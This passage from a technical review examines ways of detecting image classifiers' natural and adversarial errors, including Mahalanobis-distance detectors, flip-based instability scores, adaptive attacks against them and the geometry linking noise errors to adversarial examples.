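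The attacker can instead keep altering the picture until the logits are 2 for cat, 6 for dog and 1 for frog. The probability for dog is now 0.98, so the detector accepts the wrong answer and ranks it as more trustworthy than the correct answer to the original picture. If an attacker did this to every picture, the AUROC could fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) describe the same two cases in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of research on unfamiliar and attacked inputs. Attacks that change the input as little as possible often leave the classifier unsure, so even a simple confidence score can catch them. Attackers can avoid detection by continuing to alter the input after the classifier's answer changes. Karunanayake and colleagues suggest that some more complicated detectors may be harder to evade this way.

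Natural errors differ from adversarial ones because nobody has chosen them for their high confidence. A classifier often has lower confidence on pictures that are blurred or show an animal from an odd angle, and it also tends to get these pictures wrong. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score and has a reason to produce wrong answers with high confidence.

A confidence score may still make an attack harder, since pushing the probability up usually takes a larger change. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, the average change rose from 0.43 to 1.38, which would exceed the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench later used for CIFAR-10. But their figures don't give the smallest change an attacker needs. When they halved the range of softmax outputs that counted as typical, the average change fell to 1.08, even though the task should have become harder. The search also succeeded on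 fewer images, 63% instead of 83%, so the two averages cover different sets of images. A better search might have found smaller changes in both cases.

### Distance from the training examples

In 2018, Lee, Lee and colleagues tried to detect both attacks and unfamiliar inputs with one method in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They noted that researchers usually tested a detector on only one of these, and they knew of no detector that worked well on both.

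Lee and colleagues took a network's features, the numbers it computes in its inner layers before the logits, and measured how far they were from the nearest class. The softmax instead compares the classes with one another, so it can give "cat" a probability near 1 if the features fit "cat" much better than any other class, even when they are unlike those of any cat in the training data.

They first calculated the average features of each class in the training data, μ_c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. All classes share the same Σ. The score for an input x with features f(x) is

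M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose a network has two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. If a picture differs from the average cat by 2 in only the first feature, its squared distance is (2/2)² = 1. If another differs by 2 in only the second feature, its squared distance is (2/0.5)² = 16. The ordinary distance is the same for both pictures, but the second is much more unusual. The minus sign gives smaller distances higher trust scores, and the maximum selects the nearest class.

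Lee and colleagues chose this model because class probabilities are known to have the same form as a softmax if the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a shared covariance. This doesn't prove that a trained network's features are Gaussian, but classifying images by the nearest class average was about as accurate as using the original softmax.

They then made the detector alter each input slightly before scoring it, in the direction that raises M(x). In their tests, this widened the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector also calculates a score at several layers and adds these scores using weights it learns from examples of ordinary inputs and of inputs it should reject.

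On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.90, the distance alone 0.94, and the distance with both refinements 0.99. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary pictures, the softmax detector rejected 32% of the house numbers, the distance alone rejected 55%, and the distance with both refinements rejected 96%.

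Lee and colleagues used four existing programs to generate attacks. The detector learned its weights from the same attack it would face in one set of tests, and only from the one-step attack in another. The table gives the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Weights learned from the same attack | Weights learned only from the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 0.999 | 0.999 |
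| Basic Iterative Method | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.82 on Carlini and Wagner's attack after learning from that attack. Lee and colleagues called the attacks in the last three rows of the right-hand column "unknown" because the detector had not learned from them. All four attacks try to fool only the classifier, so the results don't show how the method would do against attackers who know about the detector, like those who defeated the earlier detectors.

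The method is also less unified than its title suggests. It uses the same formula for unfamiliar inputs and attacks, but in the main tests it learned separate weights for each. Lee and colleagues also tried using weights learned from one-step attacks to detect unfamiliar inputs. When the CIFAR-10 network was used to detect house numbers, the AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.98 to 0.84, still better than the softmax score's 0.80.

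These comparisons did not test whether detectors caught natural errors. In the tests with unfamiliar inputs, detectors were supposed to accept every picture in the classifier's usual test set, including those it got wrong, so a detector could get a perfect score while accepting every natural error. The distance may also fail to reveal such errors. If a picture of a dog produces features typical of a cat, those features lie close to the average for cats, and the method accepts the wrong answer.

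### What "unified" came to mean

Later research kept this pairing of attacks with unfamiliar inputs. Karunanayake and colleagues define "unified robustness" as making a classifier robust to both, or detecting both by the same approach. They argue that one mechanism is simpler to build, maintain and secure than two. That argument would apply equally well to natural errors, but their formal definition excludes these errors. It requires the detector to accept every input from the same distribution as the training data, including ordinary pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

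They treat attacks and unfamiliar inputs as two forms of distributional shift, in which the inputs differ from those the network learned from. A mistake on an ordinary test picture involves no shift, so they leave it out. Bahat and colleagues instead grouped the problems by whether the answer was wrong, and used image flips to look for natural and adversarial errors together.

The definition also covers only attacks on the classifier. The survey treats attacks on the detector separately, as "robust OOD detection", and reports some poor results. Kaya and others designed an attack that makes altered pictures resemble ordinary ones in the network's features. They tested it on a detector that uses the energy score, which combines all the logits. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary inputs, the detector also accepted 95% of the attacked ones, so it was no better than chance. The result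 shows what an attacker can do to a detector that relies on the network's own outputs, although the test did not include the Mahalanobis method. Karunanayake and colleagues also complain that many studies of unified robustness use only small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that most test only relatively weak attacks.

The Mahalanobis method is still in use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to text written by language models, hidden watermarks in such text, false statements and attacked images in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*. They replaced the averages and covariances with versions less sensitive to bad training examples, and let the covariance differ between classes. False statements are at least a kind of ordinary mistake, and the better of their two versions detected them with an AUROC of 0.75 without consulting a reference text.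 They did not test whether the method catches an image classifier's natural errors.

To create attacked images, Zhang and colleagues used the same four attacks as Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one newer attack on ImageNet. Their version matched or beat the older detectors in the easier tests, such as the one-step attack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than the 2018 method against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, probably because estimating so many covariances together was unstable. As in 2018, the tests used a fixed list of attacks on the classifier and didn't include an attacker who adapts to the detector.

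## One test for both: does the answer survive a flip of the image? (2018 to 2019)

Lee and colleagues addressed attacks and unfamiliar inputs together but left out ordinary mistakes. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) began with those mistakes. Their detector compares a classifier's outputs for an image with its outputs for altered copies, such as the mirror image, and uses the differences to judge whether the classifier's answer is wrong. They tested it on ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, but not on attacks. In 2019, they and Michal Irani added attacks and presented the approach as one framework for natural and adversarial errors.

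### The case for one detector

There is a practical argument for using one detector for both mistakes and attacks. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cancerous mole as harmless, the patient suffers the same harm whether the cause was poor lighting or deliberate tampering. The user also can't tell in advance which kind of error to expect, so two detectors would both have to check every picture, and their false alarms would add up. If each rejected 5% of correct answers, and they rarely rejected the same ones, the user would lose almost 10% of correct answers.

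Bahat and Shakhnarovich had already described error detection in 2018 as a more general goal than defence against attacks. They also wanted a detector that works with any existing classifier. Theirs needs only the classifier's outputs, so a company could add it to a purchased classifier without retraining the classifier or knowing its weights. The basic version runs the classifier twice for each picture, while the dropout detector needs 30 or 50 runs and access to the network's inner parts.

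A single detector can catch both kinds of error only if they share a detectable sign. Bahat and colleagues proposed that this sign is instability. Mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows, so a classifier that has recognised the cat should give nearly the same output for both versions. They observed that the output tends to change more when the answer is wrong, whether the error is natural or adversarial.

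### Measuring the change

The basic detector takes the softmax probabilities for the original picture, P, and for the transformed copy, Q, and computes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_c P_c · ln(P_c / Q_c)

The sum runs over all classes c, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they move apart. Here it is for two invented pictures with three classes:

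| Class | Stable picture: original | Flipped | Term in the sum | Unstable picture: original | Flipped | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.659 |
| dog | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.032 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.254 |
| frog | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.008 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Divergence** | | | **0.011** | | | **0.405** |

With a threshold of 0.1, the detector would accept the answer "cat" for the stable picture and reject it for the unstable one. The rejection would mean only that the classifier's answer depends on which way the animal faces. The detector couldn't determine whether the unstable picture shows a cat or a dog.

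Bahat and Shakhnarovich use two photographs from STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel images in ten classes, to illustrate how transforming an image can help catch an error that the maximum softmax probability misses. The classifier gave its answer for each photograph a probability close to 1, but one answer was wrong, and only that photograph's probabilities varied much across the transformed copies.

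The divergence can also miss doubt that the maximum softmax probability would reveal. If the output is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) for a picture and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) for its mirror image, the divergence is only 0.0003, although the classifier is practically guessing. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) pointed out this weakness when they introduced *iDECODe*, a method that uses transformations to detect unfamiliar inputs. The KL divergence performed relatively poorly in their experiments, and they measured the change another way.

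The score also depends on using transformations that don't disturb correct answers. Bahat and colleagues chose changes that could occur in ordinary photography. They included the left-right flip because the world is roughly symmetrical in that direction, and zooming in because it resembles moving the camera closer. They admitted they had no principled definition of such changes and relied on intuition.

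A flip would be a poor choice for handwritten letters, since it turns a "b" into a "d". For photographs, the direction of the flip matters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, found that the average divergence for ordinary ImageNet pictures was 0.056 after a left-right flip and 1.352 after a top-to-bottom flip. Medical images may need particular care. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that, for images of tissue, skin lesions and blood cells, the average output over altered copies differed systematically from the output for the original.

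### Why training on flipped pictures leaves a signal

Developers often add flipped copies of pictures to a classifier's training data, a practice called data augmentation. If this made the classifier's output completely unaffected by flips, the divergence would be close to 0 for every picture and the detector would be useless.

Bahat and colleagues reply that augmentation trains the classifier on each copy separately. The original and its mirror image both carry the label "cat", and the loss falls when either gets a higher probability for "cat", but the loss doesn't compare the two outputs. The classifier may therefore learn some features for cats that face left and others for cats that face right. Both sets of features give "cat" for a typical picture, but they may give different answers for a picture the classifier handles badly.

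They checked this with two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with flipped pictures and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the detector worked. The ImageNet classifier in their main tests had also been trained with flipped pictures.

Azulay and Weiss (2018) offer a related explanation in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They studied small shifts and changes of size, and concluded that augmentation makes a network ignore such changes only in pictures very similar to typical training pictures. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) later found that this learned invariance carries over mildly to unfamiliar data, but *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that it deteriorates rapidly even when the data change slightly.

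The same research gives a reason to expect false alarms. Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures and found that a one-pixel change altered the top answer up to 30% of the time. The rate was highest when they placed a small version of the picture on a black background. When they cropped pictures the way developers do for training, the rate was 5% to 14% in the five networks they list figures for. They didn't count right and wrong answers separately, but rates this high suggest some right answers are unstable too.

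### When the attacker doesn't know about the flip

Bahat and colleagues tested their score against Carlini and Wagner's attack, first with an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector. The table gives the AUROC for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class counts as a success.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet32 network | ImageNet, top-5 task |
|---|---|---|---|
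| Left-right flip | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.966 |
| Change in brightness curve (gamma 0.6) | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Zoom by 5% | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.964 |

Averaging the scores from several transformations, or taking the highest, gave similar results.

The attack has a setting that controls how confident the wrong answer should be. When Bahat and colleagues raised it slightly on ImageNet, the flip score's AUROC came close to 1, while the maximum softmax probability and the dropout detector did much worse. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the latter two eventually fell to about 0.5 or below.

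Greater confidence can make an attack easier to detect. Suppose an attacker alters a cat picture so that the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.51 and "cat" 0.49, but the mirrored copy still gets 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The divergence between the two predictions is 0.24. If the attacker raises "dog" to 0.98 and the mirrored copy's probabilities stay the same, the divergence rises to 1.48. The attacker calculated the change for each pixel in its original position, so the mirrored change is probably less effective.

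However, the outcome depends on the attack. Bahat and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in repeated steps, within a fixed limit. In a footnote, they called it much weaker and easy to detect or prevent, but gave no figures. Liu and colleagues got a different result with the closely related Basic Iterative Method. They combined the KL divergence with a left-right flip on an ImageNet classifier and chose the threshold on a separate set of examples. Their detector caught 99% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks and 80% of one-step attacks, but only 41% of Basic Iterative Method attacks. It also rejected 12% of ordinary pictures.

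A likely reason is that Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the change small, which can leave the picture close to the boundary between two classes. An attack that uses its whole budget can push the picture so far into the wrong class that the mirrored copy ends up there too. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. They tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a score based on six mild transformations, such as blurring and a two-degree rotation, but no flip. As the PGD budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, the score's AUROC for separating attacked pictures from clean ones fell from 0.83 to 0.73. The AUROC for maximum softmax probability fell from 0.37 to 0.02.

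Liu and colleagues concluded that no single transformation detects every kind of attack reliably. They trained a small network to combine the scores from nine transformations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single transformation. But they trained and tested it on the same three attacks, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new one. *AEGIS* (2026) criticizes most such detectors for using only a few measures of instability and not considering the picture's meaning.

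### When the attacker knows about the flip

To simulate an attacker who knew the detector, Bahat and colleagues treated the classifier and detector as one classifier with an extra class for rejected pictures, as Carlini and Wagner had done. Their attack on this combined classifier had to produce a chosen wrong class while keeping the divergence below the threshold, which they set to give false alarms on 1% of pictures. The table shows the results for 250 ImageNet pictures, with distances on a scale of 0 to 255.

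| Transformation | Temperature | Attacks that evade the detector | Average L2 change | Average L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, attacker unaware of it | not stated | 2% | 0.75 | 12.4 |
| Flip | 1 | 100% | 1.64 | 18.5 |
| Zoom | 1 | 97% | 1.71 | 20.2 |
| Small shift | 1 | 93% | 1.20 | 16.3 |
| Flip | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 | 51.5 |
| Zoom | 0.16 | 55% | 6.84 | 47.5 |
| Small shift | 0.15 | 84% | 4.17 | 31.8 |

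At its standard temperature of 1, the detector offered almost no protection. The attacker had to change the image about twice as much as before, but people still couldn't see the change.

The detector divides every logit by a temperature, T, before applying the softmax. Values of T below 1 exaggerate the differences between classes. Setting T to 0.125, for instance, has the same effect as raising each probability to the eighth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

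Suppose an attacker has altered a cat picture so that the classifier gives "dog" 0.50, "cat" 0.45 and "frog" 0.05. For the mirrored copy, the "dog" and "cat" values are swapped. At T = 1 the divergence is only 0.005, less than for the stable picture in the earlier example, so the detector accepts the wrong answer. At T = 0.125 the probabilities become about 0.70 for "dog" and 0.30 for "cat", and the reverse for the mirrored copy, so the divergence rises to 0.34. For the stable picture, it falls to almost 0 because "cat" is far ahead in both versions. To evade the detector, the attacker now has to make "dog" win clearly in both versions, which usually takes a larger change.

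Bahat and colleagues explain the effect similarly, saying that a low temperature concentrates the comparison on the few highest-ranked classes. With the flip and a temperature of 0.12, the detector stopped almost half of the attacks. The successful attacks needed about ten times as much L2 change as attacks made without knowledge of the detector, and they visibly damaged the pictures in the paper's examples.

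This protection was weaker against untargeted attacks. The average L2 change was 1.4 and the average L-infinity change was 19.5, which people could not easily see. Bahat and colleagues consider these attacks less interesting on ImageNet, where the wrong answer may just be a similar breed of dog. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, but an attacker who only wants to cause errors would choose an untargeted attack because it is easier. A detector meant to catch any wrong answer should also catch these.

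The 53% figure also shows only what one attack achieved. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) made four other detectors perform worse than chance while reducing the classifiers' accuracy to zero. A low temperature may also make adversarial images harder to find without removing the weakness, because the probabilities barely respond to small changes once one class is well ahead. An attack designed for this might succeed with less distortion.

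Kalita and Singh ran their own adaptive attack on four CIFAR-10 networks. It tried to produce a wrong answer and keep that answer stable under their six transformations. At a budget of 4/255, the results depended on how much weight the attack gave to stability:

| Weight on stability | Attacks that change the answer | AUROC for separating attacked from clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
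| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

With the largest weight, the attacked pictures were more stable than clean ones, but few fooled the classifier. An attacker would do better with the middle weight, where most attacks succeeded and the detector was much less useful. Kalita and Singh tried only this type of attack and don't claim that the detector would resist stronger ones.

### Ordinary mistakes

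The simple score was much worse at detecting natural errors than attacks. Bahat and colleagues plotted it for 5,000 ImageNet pictures. It separated attacked pictures well from correctly classified ones, but the scores for natural errors overlapped more with those for correct answers. This is plausible, since a dog that looks like a cat usually still looks like a cat when the image is flipped.

They therefore added a small trained network for natural errors, similar to the one in the 2018 paper. It works in four steps:

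1. Run the classifier on the original picture and on five altered copies: flipped, blurred, converted to grey, with changed contrast and with a changed brightness curve.
2. Sort the original picture's logits from highest to lowest, and put the logits for every copy in the same class order. The detector then receives values for "top class" and "runner-up" instead of "cat" and "dog".
3. Keep only the highest-ranked classes: 5 for STL-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet.
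4. Feed all the remaining logits into the network, which estimates the chance that the answer is wrong.

For ImageNet, this gives the network 120 numbers per picture, 20 for each of the six versions. The researchers trained the network on pictures outside the classifier's training data, because classifiers make unusually few mistakes on data they were trained on.

The table gives the AUROC for natural errors. The figures for the flip-type score come from the 2019 paper, and those for the trained network without altered copies come from the 2018 paper.

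| Data set | Maximum softmax probability | KL score | Trained network, original picture only | Trained network, with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, top-1 task | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

The KL score performs about as well as the maximum softmax probability, and the choice of transformation can make it worse. On STL-10, Bahat and Shakhnarovich found an AUROC of 0.809 with a flip and 0.708 with conversion to grey. On adversarially trained classifiers, the KL score did slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability, with 0.801 against 0.813 on STL-10 and 0.825 against 0.842 on CIFAR-100. The trained network still did best on these classifiers, with 0.868 on STL-10 and 0.869 on CIFAR-100.

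The trained network's advantage comes partly from the transformed copies and partly from using more of the original image's logits. On ImageNet, it improved on the maximum softmax probability by 0.033, of which the extra logits contributed 0.024 and the transformed copies 0.009. On STL-10, the extra logits contributed 0.008 and the transformed copies 0.032. The evidence that instability reveals natural errors is therefore strongest on STL-10, where the classifier was right only about 72% of the time, and weakest on ImageNet, which is larger and more realistic.

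Transformations also helped detect pictures from unknown classes. Bahat and Shakhnarovich repeatedly trained classifiers on eight of STL-10's ten classes and tested them on all ten. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they required the detector to reject misclassified pictures from the eight known classes as well as all pictures from the other two. The average AUROC was 0.715 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.716 for the trained network without transformed copies and 0.762 with them.

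### One signal, two detectors

The 2019 framework uses instability to detect both kinds of error, but it uses the simple score for attacks and the trained network for natural errors. A deployed system may receive both kinds of image with no indication of which is which.

Bahat and colleagues suggest using the simple score first to reject attacked pictures, then using the trained network to check the rest for ordinary mistakes. They give no results for this arrangement and warn that it may introduce new weaknesses. An attacker could alter a picture so that the classifier still labels it correctly and it passes the first check, but the trained network rejects it. The system would then withhold a correct answer. If rejected pictures go to a person to check, an attacker could overload that person this way.

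Using the simple score for everything would avoid the second stage but still require a compromise over the threshold. Attacked pictures tend to have much higher divergences than natural errors, so a threshold that catches most attacks and flags few correct answers can miss many natural errors. Choosing the temperature is similarly difficult, because Bahat and colleagues show that a low temperature helps against an attacker who knows the detector but don't report how it affects the detection of natural errors.

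### Does instability add anything to confidence?

Kalita and Singh tested whether instability could help detect ordinary mistakes that the classifier's confidence misses. Their score combines how often the predicted class stays the same under the six transformations with how little the top probability changes. It did worse than the maximum softmax probability in every family of networks they tested. On the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.904, compared with 0.920 for the maximum softmax probability. The KL divergence between the outputs for the original and transformed images didn't beat the maximum softmax probability on those networks either. None of the six transformations was a flip, so this doesn't directly repeat the 2019 test.

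They explain the result with the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. If a transformation changes the predicted class, then

margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the list of changes in the logits and ‖Δ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the cat picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, the margin is 2. The answer can change only if ‖Δ‖ is at least 1.41, for example if the cat logit falls by 1 and the dog logit rises by 1.

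Whether the answer changes therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The original picture already gives the margin, so the transformation adds information only if the logits move differently for right and wrong answers. Kalita and Singh compared pictures with similar margins and found that the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.515). Instability was also little help with confident mistakes, which the maximum softmax probability is most likely to miss. Among answers with a top probability of at least 0.90, the number of unchanged answers had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.692 for the combined score and 0.773 for the margin alone.

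Attacks are different because they can create a large margin for the wrong class, which makes the original output look trustworthy. A transformation such as blurring may partly undo the attacker's change and so change the logits a lot. This helps explain why the same kind of score can be very useful against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector but add almost nothing for detecting ordinary mistakes.

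Flipped copies may still help with ordinary mistakes if the detector averages the classifier's probabilities over them. Kalita and Singh averaged over flipped and slightly shifted copies and used the highest average as the score, which raised the AUROC on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks from 0.920 to 0.939. Averaging made no difference in another group of 13 networks. It can give a better estimate of the right class, while the KL score measures only disagreement. The trained network of 2018 and 2019 received the highest-ranked logits for every copy and could use them to average or to measure disagreement, which may be why it gained more from the altered copies.

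Some wrong answers also stay the same when the image is transformed. Kalita and Singh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 2% of the usual bird and cat pictures. Its accuracy on birds and cats fell from 77% to 9%, but the share of transformations that left its answers for these pictures unchanged fell only from 87% to 82%. The classifier had seen too few birds and cats to recognise them, even when the picture was slightly altered.

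## Do the two kinds of error have the same cause? (2016 to 2022)

One detector is more likely to catch both natural and adversarial errors if the same weakness in the classifier causes them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a classifier's mistakes on randomly distorted images and its mistakes under attack have a common cause.

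### The error set

Ford and colleagues start with the error set, E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each of its pixel values, and E is a region of that space. A natural error is a picture that happens to fall inside E. An attacker causes an adversarial error by moving a picture from outside E to a nearby point inside it.

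Researchers measure errors under random distortion by how often a distorted picture lands in E, and vulnerability to attacks by the distance from the original picture to the closest point of E. Both measurements depend on E, so one may predict the other.

Ford and colleagues studied random noise more closely than any other distortion. Mistakes on noisy pictures count as natural errors here because nobody chooses the noise to cause them, but they may differ from mistakes on clear photographs.

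### How noise predicts the nearest error

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had already linked random noise to attacks. It proved that if the boundary between two classes is flat or only slightly curved, a change in a random direction must be roughly √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change, where n is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55. It also showed that an attacker limited to randomly chosen directions, equal in number to 1% of the dimensions, needs a change only about 10 times the minimum. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived similar results for other kinds of noise and found that they accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

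Ford and colleagues used the simplest case, in which the boundary is a flat plane and E is everything on the far side of it, called a half-space. They added Gaussian noise, which changes each value by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Such noise also has standard deviation σ along the one direction that leads straight to the boundary. Movement in every other direction runs parallel to the boundary and can't cause an error. A noisy copy is therefore wrong only if it moves further than d towards the boundary, where d is the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. If this happens to a share μ of the noisy copies, then

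d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The formula for d doesn't contain the number of dimensions, n, but a noisy copy usually lies about σ√n from the original. In three dimensions that distance is 0.17, so the nearest error is further away than a typical noisy copy. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. Most of the noise is in directions that don't lead towards that error, whereas an attacker puts the whole change in the direction that does.

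The formula also shows why it is hard to push errors farther away. Cutting the error rate in this noise from one in a hundred to one in a million would only double the distance, to 0.48, which is still within the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

### How closely trained networks fit the formula

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

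The fit is less exact for individual pictures. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of its noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, but the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could produce any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

Two-dimensional slices through the space of pictures gave more direct evidence of a single error set. In several slices, a mistake caused by noise and a mistake caused by an attack lay in the same connected region. In one slice, an ordinary test picture misclassified as an elephant was also connected to an attacked picture with the same wrong answer. Ford and colleagues also show a slice in which the noise error and the attack error belong to different classes, so the pattern isn't universal.

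Later measurements support the idea of a large, continuous error region close to ordinary pictures. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their networks classified correctly. For each picture they found the shortest route to the boundary, then the shortest route at right angles to it, and continued this way for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction, and the boundary usually stayed close between these directions as well. This contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy and others that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. The boundary curved at every point that Paiton and colleagues measured, so the flat plane is only an approximation. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further away.

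### A limit that applies to any classifier

Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the error set. If a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No shape can keep errors further away at the same error rate, and a half-space reaches this limit exactly. The five networks they tested were already close to the limit, so they could keep errors much further from noisy pictures only by making fewer mistakes in noise.

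The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean picture at their centre. If a classifier were wrong only on the 1% of noisy copies furthest from a clean CIFAR-10 picture, with σ = 0.1, the clean picture would be about 5.7 from the nearest error, while a typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from one. The evidence that real errors lie close to clean pictures therefore comes from the measurements.

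Other researchers have applied similar geometry to whole classes of pictures to try to prove that attacks are unavoidable. Their proofs assume that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption by shrinking the same high-resolution photographs to several sizes. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, which breaks the assumption, but attacks still became easier. They leave open whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also concludes that this geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. These objections don't affect Ford and colleagues' isoperimetric argument, because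 the noise they add is Gaussian by design.

### Where the link breaks down

If noise errors and adversarial errors have the same cause, training against one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that it often does. Adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks much more accurate on noisy pictures, and training on noisy pictures gave some protection against attacks. The team also tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy on noisy pictures.

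But adversarial training made some natural errors more common:

| Test pictures | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average over many distortions | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10, blur like that of frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, most severe change in contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10, most severe fog | 76.6% | 44.2% |
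| MNIST, Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3) | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| MNIST, "pepper" noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |

The MNIST network resisted small attacks but did worse on noisy images. It had apparently learned to treat each pixel as black or white, which cancels small changes to any pixel. Ford and colleagues say this violates the assumption of a nearly flat boundary.

The results for fog and contrast matter more for a single detector for both kinds of error, because they involve ordinary photographic conditions. Unlike noise, these changes are large and affect the whole picture in a regular way. The resulting mistakes belong to the same error set, but training that pushes errors away in one direction can bring them closer in another. Belonging to the same set therefore doesn't mean that natural and adversarial errors share a cause.

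### Patterns that people do not perceive

The geometry shows where errors lie but not why training puts the boundary so close to ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributed this closeness to patterns that help classifiers but mean nothing to people.

They define a feature as any number a classifier could compute from a picture, scaled to average 0. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that f tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses both kinds. People rely on robust features such as ears and tails.

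Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own:

1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as cat.
2. They altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier called it a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal, unaltered ones.

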